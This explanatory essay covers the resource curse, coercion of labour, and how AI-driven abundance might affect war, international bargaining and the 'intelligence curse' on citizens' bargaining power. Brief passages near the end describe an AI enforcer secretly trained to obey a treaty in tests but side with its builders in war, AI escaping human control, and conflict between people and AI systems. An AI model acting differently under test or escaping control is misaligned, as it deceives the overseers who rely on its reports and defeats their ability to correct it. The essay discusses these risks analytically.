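*Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, explains why the same resource can enrich one country and impoverish another. In their model, talented people choose between running a business and grabbing resource income, for example as corrupt officials or warlords. Institutions are "producer friendly" if people in business get a fair share of the resource income without fighting for it, and "grabber friendly" if most of it goes to those who spend their time grabbing. Grabbers take only the resource income, unlike the thieves in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, but they still harm businesses, because when some people give up their businesses to grab, the remaining businesses lose customers.

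Suppose 100 people all run businesses and each earns 10. Each person who switches to grabbing lowers the earnings of every remaining business by 0.05. People keep switching as long as grabbing pays better.

| How people share the resource income | Resource income | Grabbers | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none to share | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Grabbers take everything | 180 | 20 | 900 |
| Grabbers take everything | 320 | 40 | 800 |
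| A grabber gets five times as much as a producer | 180 | 0 | 1,180 |
| A grabber gets five times as much as a producer | 320 | 8 | 1,198 |
| Everyone gets the same | 320 | 0 | 1,320 |

When grabbers take everything, the country becomes poorer as its resource income grows, because it loses more production than it gains in resources.

If *R* is the resource income, *Y* is what all 100 people would earn in business, and λ is a producer's share of the resource income divided by a grabber's, nobody becomes a grabber as long as

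λ ≥ *R* / (*R* + *Y*)

The right side is 0.15 when resource income is 180 and 0.24 when it is 320. Institutions that give producers a fifth of what grabbers get (λ = 0.2) can therefore withstand the smaller windfall but not the larger one. In the table, raising resource income from 180 to 320 under these institutions adds only 18 to total income. So a country that managed a modest windfall well may mismanage a huge one.

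Mehlum and colleagues tested the theory by building on work by the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who had found that resource-rich countries grew more slowly. Mehlum's team concluded that resources reduce income where institutions favour grabbers and raise it where they favour producers. Their model treats institutions as fixed, though, and the Brazilian evidence suggests that a windfall can corrupt them. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), the team calls this a double resource curse, because countries with bad institutions waste the windfall and also end up with worse institutions as a result of it.

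### Norway, Botswana, Nigeria and the Gulf

Ross measured how much countries relied on resources in the 1990s. The table adds how they were governed before they had much resource income.

| Country | Main resource | Exports of it as a share of national income | Government beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil and gas | 13% | Established democracy |
| Botswana | Diamonds | 35% | New democracy |
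| Nigeria | Oil | 45% | British colony, then a new democracy |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 34% | Monarchy |
| Kuwait | Oil | 46% | Monarchy |

Norway's government takes most of the country's oil profits and saves much of the money in a fund that parliament oversees. Norway's success is poor evidence that another country could do as well by setting up a similar fund. When companies found oil in its waters in 1969, Norway was already rich and had been a democracy for generations. It had honest officials, a working tax system and many other ways to make a living. It also relied much less on oil than the other countries did on their resources.

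Botswana is more encouraging. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. It held regular elections and spent much of the diamond income on schools, clinics and roads. Its chiefs had long had to consult public assemblies, which may have helped. The diamonds also lie in deep deposits, which rebels cannot easily loot. But one party governed from independence until 2024, when it lost an election and left office. Ross cites a study which found that diamonds from deep deposits, like oil, helped authoritarian rulers stay in office. Botswana's rulers may have had a similar advantage, although they had to win elections.

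Nigeria began exporting oil shortly before independence in 1960, when it had weak national institutions and strong regional rivalries. Soldiers ruled for most of the years between 1966 and 1999. The military ruler Sani Abacha alone stole billions of dollars in the 1990s. Nigeria relies heavily on oil, yet Ross notes that the United States produces more oil per person. Oil brought in enough money to make controlling Nigeria's government very profitable, but not enough to keep a large population comfortable.

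The Gulf monarchies have far more oil per citizen, so they can share the money without sharing power. Their citizens pay little or no income tax, and many have well-paid government jobs. Kuwait has had an elected parliament with real influence for much of its history, but in 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Most Gulf citizens live well by world standards, so by that measure there is little predation. But they have no lawful way to replace a ruler who stops sharing the money.

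Researchers have proposed other reasons why outcomes differ. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries. Where oil pays for public services, elites have less reason to fear that poor voters will tax them, and Dunning thinks this happened in parts of Latin America. Benjamin Smith argues that an oil boom helps a dictator most if he already has a strong party or coalition when the boom begins. Ross warns that many of the proposed conditions occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter.

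Guyana is a new test case because it was a fragile democracy when ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015. The country has about 800,000 people, and its national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. After losing a confidence vote in December 2018, the government delayed an election for more than a year. It then lost the election and refused to leave office for five months.

Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* (2026) that oil did not cause this behaviour. They blame an electoral system that gives the winner nearly all the power in an ethnically divided country, and parties with little commitment to democracy. In 2014, before anyone had found the oil, an earlier president suspended parliament to avoid a confidence vote. This is good evidence that Guyana's problems are older than its wealth, but weaker evidence that oil will not make them worse. Commercial production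 began only in 2019, and dictators elsewhere may have needed years of high revenue to entrench themselves.

### Grain and the first states

Rulers lived on wealth that was easy to seize long before anyone drilled for oil. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The origin of the state* that the kind of crop mattered more to the rise of states than the size of the harvest. In the usual account, states began because farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed kings and soldiers.

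Wheat, barley and rice ripen at a predictable time, and farmers must gather the crop quickly and store it for the year. A tax collector knows when to arrive, and can carry away grain to feed soldiers months later. Cassava and many other roots, however, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat. The roots are heavy and often rot soon after harvest, so an outsider who wanted much of the crop would have to dig it up himself and eat it quickly.

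A ruler can take food from farmers who grow no surplus. Suppose a family grows just the 100 sacks of grain it needs, and a lord takes 10 of them by force. The family goes hungry and may raise fewer children, but the lord now has a surplus to feed his guards. More productive farmland, by contrast, may not create a lasting surplus, because families may have more surviving children until they again need all the grain they grow.

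States might have made people grow grain because it was easy to tax. To rule this out, Mayshar and colleagues used soil and climate to estimate how many calories cereals and roots could produce in each place, whatever people actually grew there. Where the land gave cereals a greater advantage over roots, societies had more layers of authority above the village. The overall productivity of the land had no similar effect. The researchers also used the exchange of crops after Columbus, when maize, potatoes and cassava reached the Old World and changed which crops grew best in many regions.

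A replication study, also called *The Origin of the State*, lists another of the original paper's claims, that societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm at all. This is a serious problem for the usual account, because root farmers could also produce plenty of food. However, the test measures hierarchy, and rulers may protect people as well as take from them. Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors, as the harvest-time militia raids in Africa suggest, so farmers may have welcomed a ruler who kept bandits away. The Incas built an empire partly on potatoes, but Andean farmers had learned to freeze-dry them, which made them almost as easy to store as grain.

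### When workers are scarce

Rulers and landowners have also seized people's labour directly. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) revived the hypothesis that serfdom and slavery arise where land is plentiful and workers are scarce.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family must offer it about 100, which leaves him nothing. If he can force it to work for 40 and spends 20 on guards, he keeps 40. Now suppose the population grows and land becomes scarce, so that one more family adds only 50 to the harvest. A free family with no land of its own will work for 50, while a serf family still requires 60 sacks for food and guards, so the landowner no longer gains from forced labour.

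Domar was thinking of Russia, where the state gave soldiers land in return for service. The land was of little use to them without peasants, and the state gradually took away the peasants' right to leave.

After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, workers became scarce and land plentiful. Serfdom then largely disappeared in England, though it should have spread if these conditions promote it. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarizes the work of historians who thought the scarcity of workers had itself weakened serfdom. English landowners tried to hold down wages by law in 1351, but a peasant could often run away to a town or to another lord who needed workers and asked few questions. In much of eastern Europe, however, serfdom became harsher over the following centuries.

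*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer rewards a worker for success and punishes failure. The employer can also spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes it harder or more dangerous for the worker to refuse the job. With more guns, the employer can offer a smaller reward.

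Guns save the employer money only when the worker succeeds, because he pays no reward for failure. Suppose guns cost 7 per worker and reduce the reward he must offer by 10. If the worker succeeds half the time, guns save the employer 5 on average, which is less than they cost. If harder work raises the success rate to 90 per cent, they save him 9 on average and are worth buying. Force is therefore most profitable where the employer wants the most effort.

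When workers are scarce, the goods they make become more expensive, so employers want more effort and use more force to get it. But scarcity also gives workers better alternatives, which makes it harder to get effort from them. Employers then settle for less effort and gain less from force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that scarcity may also discourage employers who have to pay for guns before they know whether they will find any workers. In their model, coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employers and workers, even when it increases output.

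The cotton boom in the American South raised the price of what enslaved workers produced without giving them better alternatives. Demand from British mills and the invention in 1793 of the cotton gin, which separated the seeds from the fibre, made cotton highly profitable. Slaveholders moved or sold about a million people to the new cotton lands. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Free workers could earn high wages elsewhere, but armed patrols and fugitive slave laws kept enslaved people from reaching those jobs. Land was also plentiful in the northern states, but free families farmed most of it. So scarce labour gives landowners a motive for slavery, but they also need a government that will enforce it.

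Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, measured which effect was stronger among 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar had predicted, though this effect weakened as land per worker rose. All the villages had the same laws, so legal differences can't explain the result. The study explains how heavily lords used serfdom, but because everyone in these villages was already a serf, it can't explain why Bohemia had serfdom and England did not.

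### The power to leave

Someone with enough force can take some kinds of wealth without winning the cooperation of the people who produce it or live beside it. An oil well cannot move, a barn full of grain is easy to find, and an overseer can weigh the cotton each slave has picked. It is harder to seize the work of people who must use their own judgement or invest in special skills. Acemoglu and Wolitzky predict less coercion in industries where workers must make such investments for a particular employer.

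The people in these cases also could not protect themselves by leaving. Serfs and slaves risked violent punishment if they fled. Nigerians were free to emigrate, and many did, but the oil stayed behind, so the government lost little when they left. English peasants had much more bargaining power after the Black Death, because landowners needed their labour and the peasants could take it elsewhere. Norwegians could vote out a government that stole from them, so they did not need to threaten to leave.

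In the Gulf, citizens and migrants have lacked this power for different reasons. The state can sell its oil without most citizens' work, so it would lose little revenue if they left. It does need migrants, who hold most private-sector jobs, but under the *kafala* sponsorship system they have often needed their employer's permission to change jobs and, in some countries, to go home. Several Gulf governments have partly reformed this system.

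## Would AI-driven wealth give states less reason to fight?

A ruler whose revenue comes from oil can neglect his own people, but he still has to worry about foreign armies. If AI made many governments equally independent of their citizens, peace between countries would depend even more on what leaders expected to gain from one another by force.

Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that states would have little to gain by fighting. While total resources are fixed, one state can gain only at another's expense. If AI could multiply the total by a thousand, a state that now has half of it could keep the same share and become a thousand times richer. Raising that share to 90 per cent would less than double its new wealth, and the attempt might start a war in which it lost everything. At the world economy's usual growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold expansion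 would take two centuries, so no government has ever been able to expect one within the period it plans for.

### How much risk is a bigger share worth?

Suppose two states each own half of a total of 1. They can keep the equal split, or one of them can try to take 90 per cent. If it fails, it ends up with 0.05, a tenth of what it has now. The highest chance of failure it should accept is

[*u*(win) − *u*(split)] / [*u*(win) − *u*(lose)]

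where *u* is the value it puts on each outcome. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for four assumptions, including the risk aversion index of 1.4 from the US federal guideline.

| How the state values wealth *c* | Total of 1 | Total of 1,000, loser still gets 0.05 | Total of 1,000, loser gets 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally (linear) | 47% | 44% | 47% |
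| Every doubling counts equally (log) | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Risk aversion index of 1.4 | 12% | 0.5% | 12% |
| −1/*c* (index of 2) | 4.7% | 0.004% | 4.7% |

Under log utility, the bigger share adds as much utility in the rich world as in the poor one, because it multiplies the state's wealth by 1.8 in both. But the loss from failure is greater in the rich world, because failure leaves the state with a ten-thousandth of its peaceful share when the total is 1,000, compared with a tenth when the total is 1. Under −1/*c*, the gain from the bigger share also shrinks, since a state with 500 already has nearly all the utility that wealth could give it. Under linear utility, the gain grows about as fast as the loss, so abundance makes almost no difference.

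Drexler's argument therefore works only if returns diminish steeply and defeat stays as bad as it is today. If the loser's outcome also grows a thousandfold, as in the last column, every threshold returns to its original value because all the outcomes have grown in proportion. This could happen, because a victor in such a rich world could keep a conquered country far above today's living standards using little of its own wealth. The more generous a would-be aggressor expects a victor to be, the less it has to fear from losing. Its leaders may still fear defeat, which could mean prison or death for them however rich their country became.

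Drexler also argues that the value of extra wealth falls faster than log utility implies. Most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, though log utility treats the two as equal. Leaders who look ahead from today's position should likewise care little about the difference between 500 and 900. But he adds that this works only if they face the whole expansion as a single decision. If growth comes in ten separate doublings, leaders may get used to each one and want the next as much as the last. The great powers were much richer in 1914 than a century earlier, but they were still not content.

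### Aims that wealth does not satisfy

Drexler concedes that abundance does less for people who care about rank, and that a desire for power over others "remains problematic". Suppose a government values superiority over its rival at 1, parity at 0.5 and inferiority at 0. Starting from parity, it should gamble on superiority whenever the chance of failure is below 50 per cent, whether total wealth is 1 or 1,000.

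Governments can also have aims that absorb any amount of wealth, such as spreading their religion or political system as widely as possible or settling as many planets as they can. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar point about moral aims, which some people may fulfil roughly in proportion to the resources they control. These people belong in the linear row of the table, even if they have no interest in luxury.

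For a state with linear aims, a large enough prize can outweigh even the fear of nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out a simple model of a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the upfront cost, the strike pays when the prize exceeds

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

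If *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the chance of success is 10 per cent, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 9,100. A prize of 100 would be too small, but a prize of 100,000 would be enough. If the chance of success is only 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to about a million, so even 100,000 is too little. The model assumes that a state which waits gains nothing. If peace would bring it half the prize, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success would never be worthwhile, whatever the prize's size. Abundance can therefore help to prevent an attack even by a state with unlimited aims, provided that the state expects a good share of it.

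### Would conquest pay again?

Gartzke explained peace among rich countries by arguing that an invader can seize land and minerals but cannot easily seize skills. AI could reverse this. If machines did nearly all the work, most of a country's income would come from things that cannot flee or go on strike, such as land, ore, power stations and data centres. An invader would not need the local population's cooperation, because it could replace them with copies of its own AI systems.

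In the earlier example of a declining state, peace was worth $100 and attacking was worth $44 when a victor could use 40 per cent of what it won. If AI took over the work and a victor could use 90 per cent, attacking would be worth $124.

This is a serious problem for the idea that development makes conquest pointless. However, data centres are harder to capture than farmland because defenders can wipe the software and wreck the chips. A state whose industry doubles every year also gains as much from one year of peaceful building as from conquering a rival of its own size, without the war damage. That advantage lasts only until the state runs out of places to build.

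The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects industry to reach that limit. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that once robots can build more robots, access to natural resources will determine military and economic power. The sun delivers thousands of times as much energy to the Earth as people now use, mostly to oceans and Antarctica, and space has vastly more. Most of these resources are unused today, so two powers could both grow enormously without taking anything from each other, which supports Drexler's argument.

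But the leader might take nearly everything before anyone else could start. Machinery that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. A rival that got the same technology a year later might find the leader's robots already on the Moon and the asteroids, and the gap in resources could be permanent. Even though the leader had not invaded anyone, the rival would have good reason to regret not stopping the expansion while it could.

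### Fear of a rival that pulls ahead

A state that expects to come second in AI may fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. A state can have this fear even if it wants only to be safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models states that put their own survival first and understand the military potential of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It notes that people who want their country to race usually say they want to stop an adversary from dominating it, rather than to dominate others.

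Shulman thinks a lead of a year or two might be enough to defeat a nuclear power. The leading state could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage the missiles before launch. Fearon is more sceptical, and Rendall and colleagues report him arguing that countermeasures could frustrate such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable, because the attacker would have to be confident of avoiding disastrous retaliation. They warn that a rival might still attack if it believed such an advantage was coming.

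Drexler's assumptions have an awkward implication for a case he does not work through. One of the two states with 0.5 each is building an AI that will raise the total to 1,000. The other can destroy the project, leaving both with 0.5, or wait. If it waits, it may receive a fair share of 500, or the leader may crush it and leave it with 0.05. The table shows how high the risk of being crushed must be before attacking becomes the better choice. In the last column, the attack has a 20 per cent chance of causing a war that also leaves the attacker with 0.05.

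| How the fearful state values wealth *c* | If attacking is safe | If attacking has a 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Log | 75% | 80% |
| Risk aversion index of 1.4 | 38% | 51% |
| −1/*c* | 10% | 28% |

This order reverses the one in the first table. Steep diminishing returns make greed less dangerous but fear more dangerous. A state that values wealth as −1/*c* gains so little from great riches that it would give up a thousandfold expansion to avoid a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Treating losers better also has opposite effects on the two motives. If the crushed state got 50 instead of 0.05, it would be richer after defeat than it is now, so fear of poverty would give it no reason to attack. But a greedy state would then take the same risks as today.

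The prospect of sharing in the growth still gives the fearful state a reason to wait. Without it, waiting would bring that state at most the 0.5 it already has, so even a small risk of being crushed would make a safe attack worthwhile. Governments may also care more about independence than wealth. If so, the promise of a comfortable defeat will reassure them much less than these figures imply.

### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

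States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would become too strong. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would fight one over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

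Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that raise or lower the risk of such an attack and applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Patell and Guest place the two researchers among those who think preventive war least likely. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their work at the research organization RAND suggests that the danger depends on whether people believe in powerful AI. Advisers therefore face a dilemma, because explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world may also give them a reason to attack.

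Disbelief is a poor safeguard because it can disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also find little sign that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Beliefs in Beijing matter as much as the technology. The first premise examined in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

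The speed of AI progress also affects the risk of war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining theory of war to a conflict between people and AI systems, but much of the analysis fits rival states. When power shifts gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain, whereas a sudden shift gives the declining side no time to arm, find allies or negotiate. AI may cause sudden shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly and AI systems can help build their successors.

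The military value of AI is also hard to measure. Spies can count missiles, but they can learn little from an AI system's test scores about who would win a war, and one side may not know that the other has already broken into its computers. Both sides could therefore expect to win, and this danger exists however rich they are.

Taiwan adds a more familiar danger, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game set in 2026 in which the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. A war game shows what its designers find plausible rather than what governments will do, but this one illustrates how trying to stay ahead could provoke a war.

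*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Each state would hold back from a dangerous AI project, knowing that rivals could disable it, for example by cyberattack. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It would work only if states could detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a larger war, and both are in doubt.

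RAND has also published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which aims to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that is confident it can survive a rival developing AGI first has less reason to attack pre-emptively.

### Could rivals divide the future in advance?

Rivals who don't know which of them will win have a reason to agree to share the proceeds. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. Under log utility, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times the worst outcome and a hundredth of the best. Both sides would therefore prefer an equal split, which would give each of them 5,000 units.

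The gap between 100 and 5,000 comes from the assumption about utility. A government with linear utility would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to sign. Governments with log utility could still reach a deal even when one side is the clear favourite, although the terms would be less equal.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to bargain about |
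|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. The figures assume that they agree on the odds, but with log utility an equal split can satisfy both even if they are somewhat overconfident, such as when each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. If each thinks it has a 95 per cent chance, their demands add up to 12,620 units, more than there is to divide.

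Forethought concludes that rivals should negotiate early. Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will make one side a 90 per cent favourite. Whichever side the news favours, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 98 to 60 per cent of the total. Shulman gives a simpler reason to expect a deal. He thinks each bloc would dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like having its rivals at its mercy, so both should prefer an agreement that rules out either outcome. He adds that they should reach one before the chance of domination becomes obvious and a scramble begins.

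An early deal also has drawbacks. Leaders would be dividing resources whose uses they barely understand, and later generations might have to live with the result. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares of the national wealth and many immediately sold them for very little.

### Who would enforce the deal?

The winner of the race could take 10,000 units instead of the 5,000 it had promised to accept. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, then with log utility it should break the deal whenever the chance of failure is below about 7.5 per cent. A government whose utility rises linearly with resources should break it whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore make a deal easier to enforce, but someone still has to ensure that cheating carries enough risk of failure.

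Forethought discusses several ways to do this. The two powers could agree to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, which is roughly the idea behind the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one secret breakthrough can decide the contest. They could also sign an agreement for a limited period, so that a mistake in it would do less harm. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But each side might then race to be stronger by the time they renegotiate.

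AI could make other ways of enforcing a deal possible. A government could hand control of some weapons to an AI system that would retaliate if a rival broke the deal, even if the government's leaders no longer wanted to. It could also install a system that would damage its own country if the government itself broke the deal. The rival would need to inspect these systems closely, and a government might be able to hide a way to switch them off.

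The most ambitious idea is a shared enforcer. Inside a country, people trust contracts because courts and police enforce them. No institution has had that power over rival great powers, partly because whoever controlled it could rule the world. Rivals might be more willing to arm an AI system that they had built together to follow the treaty's rules. They could accept it without trusting it completely, as long as they preferred it to war or to the risk of falling hopelessly behind. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem that keeps states from trusting a rising power's promises. The American states set a partial precedent when they placed a federal government above themselves, as did members of the European Union when they gave up some of their powers in return for common rules.

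However, AI may make commitments harder to keep before it makes them easier to enforce, because the faster it changes the balance of power, the sooner a state can gain by breaking a promise. Higher stakes give states more reason to negotiate, but they also make the risk of losing harder to tolerate, and a frightened government may attack before anyone has built an enforcer it trusts. The idea depends on AI improving cooperation faster than it improves a state's chances of seizing everything, and there is no evidence yet about which will happen first.

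Some bargains also change the balance of power. Goldstein, following Fearon, gives the example of the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has a military advantage. An agreement to divide the world's AI chips could have the same problem. If more chips bring faster progress, a state that gives some up will be weaker in the next round of talks.

Shulman also thinks it would be hard to check whose orders an AI system would follow in a crisis. Its builders might have trained it to obey the treaty in every test but to side with them in a war. Intelligence agencies already fail to find all the flaws in ordinary software such as Windows. Shulman suggests that rivals could write the code and choose the training data together, so that each could inspect everything that went into the system. If that is not enough, each could train its own copy from the same code and data, but each would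 then have a system that might help it build weapons of mass destruction.

A lasting agreement would not necessarily be just. Its terms would reflect how much power each side had when it signed, and an enforcer that never weakened could preserve them indefinitely. Leaders could also divide the gains among themselves and leave out their own citizens.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence and finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, can create conditions for cooperation. A threat to both sides gives each a reason to slow down that does not depend on how they divide the gains.

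### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Without an enforcer, the country in the lead could still try to convince others that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint and apply it to the United States. Governments usually make promises credible by arranging to lose something, such as money or reputation, if they break them. AI-driven wealth weakens this method because a $100 billion penalty, which would matter today, would mean little to a government whose economy was about to grow a thousandfold. Reputation would also matter less to a country that no longer needed allies. Even if its present leaders were sincere, overwhelming power could change what they wanted, and their successors might not be sincere.

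Restraint can be useful even if it is only partly credible, because rivals have other reasons to doubt that they are in danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to crush China. The overall risk is 12.5 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent limit above which a safe attack is justified for the most cautious kind of state in the earlier table. If American promises and inspections cut the last probability to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 5 per cent, and even that state would do better to wait.

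## Would those who control AI still need everyone else?

A treaty that divided the gains from AI fairly between governments would not guarantee their citizens a share. Today most governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes, staff the army and can vote or revolt. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to weaken each of these reasons, and they call the result the intelligence curse.

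### From AI income to lost bargaining power

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine start from the premise that governments and companies serve ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. Technology companies pay engineers high salaries and do their laundry because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax.

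If AI could do nearly every job at lower cost, companies would stop hiring and most people would lose their wages. Governments would then collect little income tax and would depend on taxing the owners of AI systems, data centres and power stations. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. If that figure rose towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent), Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that what they call the "intelligence curse" had begun.

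Such a government would get no money back from a school or a clinic, so it would have no financial reason to fund one. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but they could not pay them. People without an income would also lose their influence as customers, because companies would earn more by selling chips, energy and land to one another. These people could no longer bargain by threatening to strike or emigrate. They might still have the vote, but Drago and Laine doubt that it would protect them for long once the government had no other reason to listen.

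The comparison with rentier states understates the problem. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI might replace them. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them.

But the source of a ruler's income does not determine how he treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such welfare is only as secure as the threat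 of revolt, which AI surveillance and armed drones could end permanently. If they are right, citizens are in most danger when they can no longer threaten the ruler, which could happen before or after they lose their wages.

### Could the labour share fall to zero?

The economist Pascual Restrepo makes the best case for the economic half of the argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may keep other jobs, such as live performance, but they will earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

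Let *Q* be the economy's computing power and *H* the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work. The labour share then cannot exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

This tends to zero as *Q* grows and *H* stays the same. In the table, *H* is 100 and each unit of computing power, or its human equivalent, produces one unit of income.

| Computing power | Total wages | Total income | Labour share | Output lost if everyone stops work | Part of owners' income needed to double all wages |
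|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Wages do not fall in this example, but workers lose nearly all their power to disrupt the economy. Today a strike can do damage out of proportion to the strikers' pay, because machines are of little use without people. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. In his model, people and machines can eventually produce without needing each other, so a general strike would reduce output by no more than the strikers' wages.

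Abundance might still turn out well because the growth that makes workers easier to ignore also reduces the share of owners' income needed to support them. As the last column shows, doubling everyone's wages would take all of the owners' income in the first row but only 1 per cent of it in the last.

Restrepo even argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much to stay. This argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks any resulting fall in wages would be limited, and that wages and rents together would still rise, but higher rents would not help people who own no land.

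Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose badly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, machines take over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other work. If the obstacle is not knowing how to automate a task, pay for that task can drop suddenly when someone works out how, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large premiums.

The labour share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the human equivalent at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ per person. With eight billion people, total human capacity would be at least 8,000 times as large as computing capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match human capacity after 13 years on the low estimate and 23 on the high one. The labour share could still be as high as 50 per cent then, but ten more doublings would cut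 the maximum to 0.1 per cent. These dates are very rough, since AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Two economists who take these scenarios seriously are unsure that labour's share of income will collapse. Alex Imas directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell is head of economics at the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026 Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists had been "famously terrible at forecasting". Two centuries ago David Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines did take over most of the jobs he knew, but people spent the savings on new services, and employment among Americans of prime working age is now close to its record high.

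Imas thinks something similar could happen again if customers value having a person involved. A patient might accept that AI makes the diagnosis but pay extra for a doctor to deliver it. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the absence of a person. If customers insist on a person no matter what the machine can do, his ceiling on wages does not apply to that work.

In one of Imas's experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same for the AI print. So people pay for a connection with the artist, but an artist cannot sell that connection on a large scale.

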